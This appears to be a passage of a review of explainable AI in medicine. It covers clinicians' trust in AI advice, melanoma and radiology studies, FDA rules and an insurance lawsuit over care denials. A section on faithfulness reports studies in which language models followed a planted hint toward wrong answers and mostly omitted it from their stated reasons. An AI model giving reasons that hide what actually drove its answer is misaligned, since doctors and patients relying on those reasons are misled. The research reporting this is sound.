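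The studies' results differed most when the advice was wrong. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust, as they should. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers measure whether clinicians trust the right outputs instead of trying to increase trust in general. They also note that little of this research resembles current practice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings and only three used large language models, so the results may not apply to a doctor who can question a chatbot about its answer.

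### The case for accuracy over explanation

If explanations do so little, perhaps hospitals should ignore them and buy the model with the best record. The ethicist Alex John London argued for something like this in a 2019 paper that Buijsman discusses at length. Doctors have often used treatments that worked before anyone understood why. They gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. London sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard, since a less accurate model means more missed diseases and more unnecessary tests.

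The philosophers Durán and Jongsma also think a doctor can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose from a reliable system that nobody can explain. To count as reliable, the system must score well on tests and its output must fit what experts know about the subject. A model that diagnosed pneumonia from bone density would fail their standard even if it did well on a ward where most of the elderly patients happened to have pneumonia.

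Someone still has to discover that the model is using bone density. Another philosopher, Krishnan, argues that organisations can find bias by looking at outcomes, without any explanation. In this case, a hospital could compare how often the model predicted pneumonia in patients over 80 with how often they actually had it. That check would have exposed the age model before any clinician saw its output, and Jabbour also recommends careful validation before hospitals start using a model. But this method finds only the biases that someone thinks to look for. Heat maps could help here, because a developer who saw bones highlighted repeatedly across 500 of them would have a good idea of what to test next. The developer would also have far more time to work it out than a doctor with a patient waiting.

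Accuracy figures also need to be specific to the kind of patient being treated. Suppose a model is right about 97 per cent of patients under 80 and 60 per cent of those over 80, and one patient in ten is over 80. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 60 = 93.3 per cent. A doctor who knows only that figure will trust the model far too much when she treats an 85-year-old. Showing her the 60 per cent figure on screen would probably help her more than any heat map.

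Buijsman replies, as in CK's case, that the whole procedure has to be accurate, not just the software. Jackson and colleagues cite an example in which access to a chatbot did not improve physicians' performance on a diagnostic reasoning task, even though the chatbot did better than they did. A more accurate model is no use if doctors ignore it, and it can do harm if they stop checking it. Buijsman concludes that decision makers need enough information to judge when to follow an output and when to reject it.

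Buijsman admits that feature attributions and counterfactuals have mostly failed to provide this, but blames these methods rather than explanation itself. People who see these explanations usually can't predict the system's next output any better, so they probably haven't understood the system. Explanations designed to make a particular task easier to check have reduced over-reliance in a few studies. This defence is reasonable but risks becoming impossible to refute, because anyone can say that a failed explanation wasn't a proper one.

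Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results, there is no results-based argument against using it, so Buijsman and London disagree less than they first appear to. If results are what count, a hospital should test doctors and the model together, including on cases the model gets wrong. The model's score alone isn't enough, nor is a survey showing that doctors like the explanations.

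Two medical systems that Buijsman describes avoid the problem by changing what the AI does. One helps doctors who suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possibilities to consider and tests that would reduce the uncertainty, and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, who can explain it from test results she knows how to read. The other, tested in a Swedish breast-screening trial, replaced one of the usual two radiologists with AI. The remaining radiologist and the AI read each scan independently, so the radiologist didn't need a heat map to decide whether to believe the AI. Either could flag a scan for follow-up, and the trial found more cancers with less work.

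### When US law relies on the doctor to check

American law gives software developers a reason to care about explanations even if the evidence for them is weak. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports doctors' decisions from the definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the current guidance, sets out:

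1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

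The first criterion rules out an exemption for every system in Jabbour's experiment, because software that analyses X-rays is a device whether or not it shows a heat map. The fourth criterion matters for software that suggests possible diagnoses from information such as symptoms and laboratory values. The guidance is also more lenient towards software that drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings than towards software that analyses the image itself.

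Professionals need something quite different from a heat map to review a recommendation independently. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the intended patients, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review adds that the professional should get relevant information about the particular patient, including what is unknown. For example, a screen might show that the developer tested the software only on adults under 75 and that this patient's kidney result is missing. A doctor treating an 82-year-old could act on both facts.

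The FDA issued the current version of its guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing one from 6 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows how the agency reads the law. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the FDA now considers time pressure under the fourth criterion. If a doctor must decide urgently, the agency thinks she may not be able to review the basis for a recommendation. The guidance would let the FDA leave certain software unregulated if it predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not if it predicts trouble within 24 hours. This is sensible, though Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't said what counts as time-critical.

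For exempt software, the professional's own check replaces the FDA's. Jabbour's results make that worrying, because the clinicians in her study were shown the basis for the prediction and still followed it. Exempt software doesn't read images, and a doctor may find it easier to spot a wrong potassium level than to interpret a highlighted bone. But the law's wording concerns what the software is intended to enable, so a developer can meet it without showing that doctors catch mistakes. Developers could test this fairly cheaply by giving doctors recommendations, some of them wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones they reject.

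## Dermatologists and radiologists given reasons in clinical language

A heat map can show a doctor where to look, but not what the software found there. Doctors already have names for the signs they look for, so some developers have trained software to report its findings in those terms. In each of two prostate MRI studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, ten radiologists rated feature attributions poorly for trust and usefulness, and the attributions didn't help them detect lesions. A third study gave seven radiologists interactive explanations in clinical terms, and reported good results for understanding, trust and accuracy. These studies are too small to support firm conclusions. The larger experiments, on skin cancer and on CT and MRI scans, have had more mixed results.

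### Software that names what it found

Melanoma causes most deaths from skin cancer, and early melanomas can look much like harmless moles. Dermatologists examine suspicious spots under magnification for features such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system around a list of these features. Fourteen dermatologists, who knew the true diagnosis in each case, marked the features on 3,611 images of melanomas and moles. The software learned to detect each feature separately. It used a checklist similar to the one doctors use, and diagnosed melanoma whenever it detected at least two melanoma features.

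A doctor using the system saw the image, the diagnosis and the name of a feature, with a note on whether the evidence for that feature was strong or weak. An outline marked where in the lesion the software had detected the feature. The dermatologists who advised on the design disliked coloured heat maps because the colours hid the lesion. If the feature named was black dots at the edge, the doctor could look for them inside the outline, and if she found none, she had a definite reason to doubt the output.

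These explanations were also unusually faithful, because the software could reach a diagnosis only through the features. The outlines are less certain to be faithful, since they came from Grad-CAM. This design didn't reduce accuracy. The system's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles identified correctly, was 81 per cent, compared with 80 for a conventional version. It also focused much more on the lesion and less on the surrounding skin, where a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark can mislead a model. However, the software can't use patterns that dermatologists haven't yet noticed.

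### More trust without more accuracy

To test the system, Chanda and colleagues had 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, diagnose the same images in three rounds at least two weeks apart. Nobody told them the images were the same. They worked without the software in the first round, saw its diagnosis in the second, and saw both its diagnosis and its explanation in the third.

The clinicians' balanced accuracy was 66.2 per cent when they worked alone and 72.3 per cent with the AI's diagnosis. Adding the explanation brought it to 73.2 per cent, a rise that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians did better than before and 34 did worse.

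Explanations had a much clearer effect on how the clinicians felt. Their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12 per cent and their trust in the software's diagnoses by about 18 per cent, even though the software gave the same diagnoses in both rounds. They also agreed with the software slightly more often. When it was wrong, they agreed with it 63 per cent of the time without explanations and 67.9 per cent with them. That increase wasn't statistically significant either, but there is no sign that naming the features helped doctors catch mistakes.

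The clinicians' trust also barely changed with the strength of the evidence the software reported. On a scale from 1 to 10, their trust averaged 6.95 when the software reported strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it didn't.

One reason may be that some clinical terms are hard to check. When the software called a lesion a mole, its most common explanation was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. One of the dermatologists who prepared the training images had used this label for most of the moles. The label doesn't describe a specific feature for a doctor to look for, and many participants disagreed with it.

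Doctors don't apply the more specific terms very consistently either. Chanda and colleagues measured how much the features chosen for the same image overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.28 between two clinicians and 0.27 between a clinician and the software. So a doctor who can't see a feature in the software's explanation may be right to reject it, but a colleague might well have seen it.

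### Why a second melanoma study found a gain

A year later, some of the same researchers found that explanations improved accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as each diagnosed 16 lesions, half of them melanomas. The first time, the software gave them its diagnosis without an explanation. At least two weeks later they diagnosed the same lesions with explanations, and their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent (p = 0.013). With 16 lesions each, 2.8 points amounts to about one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

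Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the different result. Participants in the earlier study also had to rate their confidence and trust, which may have distracted them. The newer software was more accurate, at 86.5 per cent. It also showed only the feature it detected with the highest confidence, whereas they say the older version showed every feature it had detected.

The last of these reasons is doubtful because, according to the 2024 paper, the system showed a low-confidence feature only when it had found no high-confidence one. Better software alone doesn't account for much either, because dermatologists had the same software in both rounds of the new study. Its accuracy matters here only if it also improved the explanations.

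Explanations added 0.9 points in one study and 2.8 in the other, but a rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The true effect may be a gain of a point or two in both studies. It may also be smaller, because the explanations always came last and some of the gain may have come from practice. Neither study had a group that saw the diagnosis twice without an explanation, so the effect of practice is unknown.

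The eye tracking gives some idea of how dermatologists used the explanations. Without explanations, their eyes settled on an average of 14.2 points when they agreed with the software and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Dermatologists looked at more points when they disagreed, whether or not they had explanations, and the explanations added only two or three points in either case. When the software was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the rounds with and without explanations.

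The newer explanations were also less closely tied to the diagnosis. To train the software on extra images that nobody had marked up, the researchers gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so the diagnosis no longer had to follow from the features on the screen. Doctors did at least as well with these explanations as with the more faithful ones, perhaps because they could still look for black dots regardless of how the software had reached its answer.

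In both studies the doctors with explanations scored lower than the software in its own tests, so there is no evidence of complementary performance. All the lesions had been suspicious enough for a biopsy. Most lesions in an ordinary clinic are plainly harmless, so the effect there could be quite different.

### Radiologists and four kinds of help

Unlike the melanoma software, whose reasons came from a fixed list, a language model can write out a whole argument. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested how radiologists respond to such arguments. In the study, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience each diagnosed the same 20 cases, giving 2,020 assessments. Each case came from a series of picture puzzles in the New England Journal of Medicine and had a few sentences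 about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words.

Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned radiologists to four groups. One group of 24 worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, with its mistakes left in. In one of these groups, 24 radiologists saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. In another, 30 saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, much as doctors often set out the possibilities themselves. The remaining 23 saw a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

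| Format | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first answer), 80% (any of the five) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3–80.0% (first answer) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Where the last column has two figures, the lower one is for cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was correct, and the higher one is for cases in which both were wrong.

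Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored highest by a clear margin. They scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists tell when GPT-4 was wrong.

Their own figures don't support that explanation very well. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw only the diagnosis. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, radiologists accepted it 94.0 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent when the reasoning was sound. If they had been judging the diagnosis by the argument, they should have accepted fewer of the diagnoses that came with faulty reasoning. They may have recognised the right answer from the scan.

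The ranked list did surprisingly badly. GPT-4's first answer was wrong in seven of the 20 cases. In three of those the right answer was second on the list, yet radiologists accepted most of the wrong first answers. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. The result counts against the hope, based on a few small studies, that showing doctors alternatives makes them weigh the evidence. But GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format, and some may have been more convincing than others.

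### A better format or better advice

It is hard to say how much the format mattered, because GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when asked to reason step by step. It got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Each case is worth 5 points of a radiologist's score, so the extra correct answer could account for up to 5 points of step-by-step reasoning's 7.2-point advantage, even if nobody read the reasoning.

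Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways, with different results. They first looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists scored 77.6 per cent on these cases without AI, 89.6 per cent with the bare diagnosis, 95.8 per cent with the ranked list and 94.0 per cent with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning had no significant benefit here. However, the scores are so high that GPT-4 probably made few mistakes in these cases, so they are weak evidence about whether reasoning helps people catch mistakes.

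The other check was a regression on all the cases that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare diagnosis (p = 0.016). But in another analysis, which adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.081).

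Step-by-step reasoning may well help, but this experiment doesn't establish that. A cleaner test would show the same diagnoses, some of them wrong, to two groups of radiologists, one with an argument for each diagnosis and one without. The language model alone did better than every group of radiologists, so even the format that helped people most didn't produce complementary performance.

The researchers ran the experiment in late 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, and current models are much more capable. A model that is right more often will raise doctors' scores in any format, and Spitzer and colleagues think ranked lists might then do better. But doctors who see fewer mistakes may get less practice at spotting them.

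### Nurses who accepted advice they trusted less

Doctors may also doubt an output and accept it anyway. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, ran a pilot study with 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 short invented cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, accepted or rejected the advice, and answered three questions about trust on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the advice had been correct and won or lost points.

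On average, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones, after adjustment for other factors, so the wrong ones seemed less convincing even before participants learned the answer. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They also rejected about one in six of the correct ones, although that figure includes some cases where they ran out of time before answering.

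A hospital that measured only trust would have missed this. A nurse who doubts a recommendation may have no better idea, or no way to check it. Choudhury and colleagues note that they can't tell from their averages whether the people who accepted a wrong recommendation were the ones who doubted it.

The pilot has other limits. Diagnosis isn't usually a nurse's main job, and the researchers weren't testing how well the participants could diagnose on their own. The system was wrong more than half the time, and no sensible hospital would use one that unreliable. The study also didn't compare different explanations, so it can't show whether better reasons would have led participants to reject the outputs they doubted.

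### Whether written reasons match the model's own

The first melanoma system had to go through its features to reach a diagnosis, but a language model such as GPT-4 can write a sensible argument for an answer it reached in some other way. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes one sign of this problem, where a model argues for the same answer to two contradictory questions. For example, a model might give plausible reasons for answering yes both when asked whether the left kidney is larger than the right and when asked whether the right is larger than the left. The paper found that newer models, which reason at length before answering, were generally more faithful but still not entirely so.

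In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro more directly, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. They asked each model to give up to five reasons for its answer and to quote the words in the question that each reason depended on. When they blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again, the answer changed only about 10 per cent of the time.

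This result may be less damning than it sounds, because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. If a question mentions both a fever and a temperature of 39.5°C, blacking out one leaves the other. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same criticism, that removing a single step can't distinguish a reason the model didn't need from one that repeated another.

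In another test, whose results are harder to explain away, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74 to 85 per cent of the time, although they had answered at least 86 per cent of the questions correctly without the hint. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasons. Claude mentioned it in about half of its answers but followed it just as often. A reader would have seen a medical argument for the wrong answer, usually with no sign that the answer came from the hint.

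But a model's written reasons can affect its answer. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) studied two smaller medical models that answer questions about scans. They changed one clinical detail in a model's written reasoning, such as "present" to "absent", and let the model continue to its answer. One model changed its answer to match in 73.5 per cent of the cases where it should have, and the other in 61.6 per cent. Both were least likely to follow the change when left and right were swapped, which is an alarming weakness in a report that a surgeon might use. These models' answers therefore usually depend on the written reasoning, but this doesn't show that the reasoning accurately describes what the model detected in the scan.

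### When a doctor needs the real reasons

For a single diagnosis, a doctor can often manage without a faithful explanation, meaning one that reports how the model actually reached its answer. Suppose a language model writes that a lesion is probably a melanoma because it has black dots at the lower edge and a grey patch in the middle. If the dermatologist looks and finds both, they are evidence of melanoma whether or not they influenced the model's answer. If she finds no dots, she has caught a mistake, however the model came to make it.

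An explanation can mislead a doctor by leaving something out. A model could list three features that are present in the image but omit a fourth that points to a harmless mole. A doctor who checks only the listed features will find them all correct. She is better protected if she examines the image before reading the reasons. Radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described doing this with chest X-rays: they read the film, formed a preliminary diagnosis, consulted the AI and then went back to the film to compare. This order may have a drawback, since Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if they came before doctors had formed a view, but hardly helped if they came later.

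Faithfulness also matters when a doctor treats the AI as a second opinion. Suppose a radiologist has read the referral letter and the scan and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of pneumonia. A model that flags 80 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 20 per cent of those without it flags this patient. If it reached that answer from the scan, independently of her, she should raise her estimate to 80 per cent. But if it copied the suspicion from the referral letter, as the models in Afolabi's test copied the hint, she has already taken that evidence into account and her estimate should stay at 50 per cent. The written reasons might describe the same cloudy patch in both cases, so confirming that the patch is there would not show her whether the model's answer was independent. The hospital could avoid the problem by not giving the model the letter, but the model would then lose some useful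 information about the patient.

A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs faithful reasons even more, because it has to know how the system will behave with future patients. A model that relied on patients' ages, like the biased one in Jabbour's experiment, could still come with fluent explanations that cite cloudy lungs.

All of this assumes that the reader knows what the features mean and can compare the reasons with the image. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin diagnosis experiments in which Xu and colleagues showed explanations written by language models to lay people and primary care physicians. The explanations made lay people more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its wrong advice.

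## Patients told that AI shaped their diagnosis or coverage

If software reports black dots at the edge of a lesion, a dermatologist can look for them herself, but her patient usually can't. When researchers ask patients what they want to know about AI in their care, most of the answers are about whether a doctor checked the output, who is responsible for it and how well the software did in tests, rather than what the software found.

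### What patients say they want

For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) collected questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. Staff gave the forms to willing patients, about half of them in radiology departments, so the results don't represent the patients of any particular country. Patients chose how they would like a diagnosis made if AI and doctors were about equally accurate. Of the 12,652 who answered, 72.9 per cent wanted the two to work together with the doctor making the final decision, 6.6 per cent wanted doctors to work without AI, and 4.4 per cent wanted AI to work alone.

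Another question offered a choice between an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" whose reasoning was comprehensible and one with "a higher accuracy" whose reasoning was not. Respondents chose the comprehensible one in 70.2 per cent of 12,563 answers. Busch and colleagues conclude that patients would give up some accuracy for an explanation, but the question didn't specify how much. Someone might accept 94 per cent accuracy instead of 95 but refuse 80. The question also didn't specify whether the patient or the doctor had to understand the reasoning.

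Patients gave these answers in 2023, when 72 per cent of them said they knew little or nothing about AI. AI has since become better than doctors at some diagnostic tasks, and patients who want a doctor to overrule AI that is as accurate as the doctor may feel differently about AI that makes half as many mistakes. The sickest patients may be the hardest to persuade, since 26 per cent of those in very poor health would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 50 per cent of those in very good health.

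Patients also disagreed about which mistakes matter most. 46.5 per cent preferred an AI that missed almost nothing but often raised false alarms, and 36.3 per cent preferred one that rarely raised false alarms but sometimes missed a diagnosis. A hospital that tells patients only that its software is right 93 per cent of the time leaves out which kind of mistake the software makes more often.

Smaller studies give a better idea of what patients would ask a doctor. Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025), in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, held online discussions in late 2022 with 42 American patients about AI in heart care, such as a stethoscope that classifies murmurs. Thirty-one of them (73.8 per cent) thought it important for the provider to explain how an AI result had led to a decision about their care. That percentage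 is only a rough guide, because the group was small and 34 of its members were graduates. The patients wanted to know who made the software, what it would cost them and whether their doctor agreed with it. One wanted to know that "people like me have been represented in the tests". Most wouldn't think less of a doctor who disagreed with the AI, and some would think more highly of that doctor.

In *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, Browning, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 130 members of British prostate cancer support groups about AI that helps a pathologist, a doctor who examines tissue, to read a biopsy. The item most often rated important was knowing who was ultimately responsible for the diagnosis, chosen by 105 of 128 patients (82.0 per cent). Patients generally cared more about how developers had tested the software, and how it compared with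 a pathologist, than about how it was built. While 94 per cent would be comfortable with AI assistance if a pathologist took responsibility, only 23 per cent would accept an all-clear that no pathologist had checked. The groups had at least 1,092 members, so at most 12 per cent replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Patients differ much more over how involved they want to be. Two-thirds of Stroud's group thought it important to take part in deciding whether to use AI in their care, but only about a quarter of Browning's patients wanted to make that decision themselves. One American said of consent, "I could not care less."

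A doctor could meet most of these requests in a minute or two. She might say, "The software flagged this area. I looked at it and agreed, because the cells have the irregular shape we see in cancer. I'm responsible for the diagnosis." That tells the patient whom to question and gives a second pathologist something to check. The patient can't judge the cells, but she can often check facts about herself. If the doctor adds that the software rated the patient's risk as high partly because she smokes, a patient who has never smoked can point out a mistake the doctor might have missed.

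A doctor's agreement with an AI is weaker evidence that the AI is right than many patients probably assume. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment often followed the biased model's predictions, although they were free to reject them. All the patients in Browning's survey wanted a record of the AI's output. Such a record would help patients decide how much weight to give the doctor's agreement if it also showed what the pathologist thought before seeing the output.

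### Warning people about a model's limits

Patients say they want to know a system's limitations, but this information may not help them judge its outputs. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this in October 2025 with 418 adults in the UK, most of whom had no experience of such software. Each participant saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how reliable that prediction was likely to be, and a heat map. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and estimated its accuracy. The 10% who best estimated the software's accuracy earned a bonus.

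The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five introductions. One group saw no example predictions. A second saw examples in which the software was confident, a third saw examples in which it was unconfident, and a fourth saw one of each. The fifth saw one of each and a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image of the same lesion could change the prediction a great deal.

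People who received the warning trusted the predictions more than those who saw no examples, at about 73 out of 100 compared with 67. Ventura and colleagues had expected the warning to improve calibration most. Perhaps the developers' candour reassured the people who received it. The examples alone made no significant difference to trust, whether they showed the software at its best or its worst.

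The effect on calibration was small and inconsistent. The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the software's performance, such as its accuracy and the share of melanomas it caught. The warned group and the group without examples differed on only three of the six measures in how closely their trust matched performance. Those differences are hard to interpret, because raising everyone's trust by six points brings it closer to a high benchmark and further from a low one, even if nobody has understood the warning.

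The cases people saw mattered far more than the introductions. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 images, and the set accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance. The introductions added about 3 per cent. People seem to have noticed roughly how good the predictions in their set were, but their trust didn't match performance any better as they saw more images.

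A patient with one mole needs to know whether to doubt one prediction. The study didn't measure whether participants could judge this, because it compared each person's average rating with the software's performance over a whole set. The participants were also looking at strangers' skin, and might have studied a picture of their own more carefully.

The warning might have worked better if people could have acted on it. For example, someone who knows that lighting and angle affect a skin-checking app's score could photograph a mole three times. If the scores were 20, 75 and 40, she would learn that the app isn't reliable for this mole. If they were similar, she would have ruled out inconsistency between those photos, though the app could still be wrong.

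### A nursing-home stay that ended after 19 days

Patients can also encounter AI through their insurer, and may then disagree with both the software and the company using it. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of the industry. Lokken's family thought he still needed rehabilitation and paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023.

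The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, software from a UnitedHealth subsidiary called naviHealth. The software compares a patient with about six million others in its database and estimates how long she will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. It also estimates how much her abilities will improve, how much therapy she will have, and what help she will need when she leaves.

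The families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care. According to Potter, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to averages across patients, it would have given staff a strong reason to treat the estimate as a deadline.

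UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but can't refuse it. If a coordinator isn't sure that a case meets Medicare's criteria, she refers it to one of about 122 doctors, who reviews the patient's records and decides without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software to plan for patients' discharge and to help decide when to review each stay.

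Both accounts could be partly true, because the date of a review can affect whether a patient loses her coverage. If every review carried a 10 per cent chance of refusal, a patient reviewed three times during her stay would have a 27 per cent chance of losing coverage, compared with 10 per cent for a patient reviewed once. If a low estimate from nH Predict leads to earlier or more frequent reviews, more patients will be refused even if the doctors never see the estimate.

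The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the families' account, but UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software, so we can't tell from the increase how much the software contributed.

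### Where the lawsuit stands

No court has decided whether nH Predict led to wrongful refusals. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth said in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the families can try to prove that software made them instead. The case is now about who made the decisions, which is also what Browning's patients most wanted to know. It may end without a ruling on whether Lokken still needed care.

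In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the AI tool nH Predict works, what its developers intended it to do and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company can withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the tool. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) reports that the families suing the company won all or part of what they asked for in six of seven categories. They have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*).

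### What a patient needs to check a refusal

Federal law sets out when Medicare pays for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, so a patient doesn't need nH Predict's source code to check a refusal. SafeRent's applicants had no such public standard to compare their scores with. Medicare's rule requires, among other things, that the patient need skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day, and that "as a practical matter" only an inpatient facility can provide it. A refusal that shows how this rule was applied to her gives her a lot to check, as in this invented case.

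| What the notice should give | Example | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| The coverage rule | She must need skilled care every day that only a nursing facility can practically provide | Whether this is what the law says |
| The clinical facts | She has therapy three days a week and can walk 50 metres with a frame | Her therapy timetable and medical notes |
| How the facts fail the rule | Three days a week isn't daily, and a therapist could visit her at home | Whether her doctor ordered more, and whether her home is suitable |
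| The reviewer | The doctor's name and specialty, and the date of the latest records the doctor read | Whether anyone saw last week's notes |

If her timetable shows five sessions a week, she can send in a copy. If she lives alone up two flights of stairs, she can explain why home visits wouldn't work. Her own doctor can help with the medical points and ask to speak to someone who has read the same notes.

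She could do very little with an explanation of the software's estimate. If the insurer told her that patients like her usually leave after 17 days, and 17 is the median, half of those patients stayed longer, and she couldn't tell from the figure which half she belongs in. Some of them may also have left because their own insurers stopped paying, so the estimate may partly reflect earlier refusals. A counterfactual explanation, such as "the estimate would have been 24 days if you had been living alone", could reveal a wrong input. But correcting that input would change only the estimate, and she would still have to show that she met the coverage rule.

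### Medicare's rules on refusals

Since 2024, Medicare's rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical need on the patient's history, her doctors' recommendations and her clinical notes. Guidance from February 2024 allows a plan to use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but not to end her coverage based on that prediction alone. A doctor or another suitably qualified professional must review any refusal on medical grounds.

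The rules on notices are less helpful, because the patient gets the reasons late. A nursing facility must give her a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, normally at least two days before her coverage there ends. The notice gives the end date and tells her how to appeal. UnitedHealth Group notes that she gets a second document, the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, only if she appeals. That document has to give the specific reasons, the coverage rule and the facts about her that the plan relied on, which covers the first three rows of the table. The regulation's list of required contents doesn't include the reviewer's name or any software that prompted the review.

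So a frail patient or her relative has about two days to decide whether to challenge a decision, and must do so without seeing the reasons for it. A rejected tenant can see her file before she disputes it. Sending both documents together would take the insurer little extra work, since a doctor who has properly reviewed the case already has the reasons. It would also let patients see when they have no grounds for a challenge.

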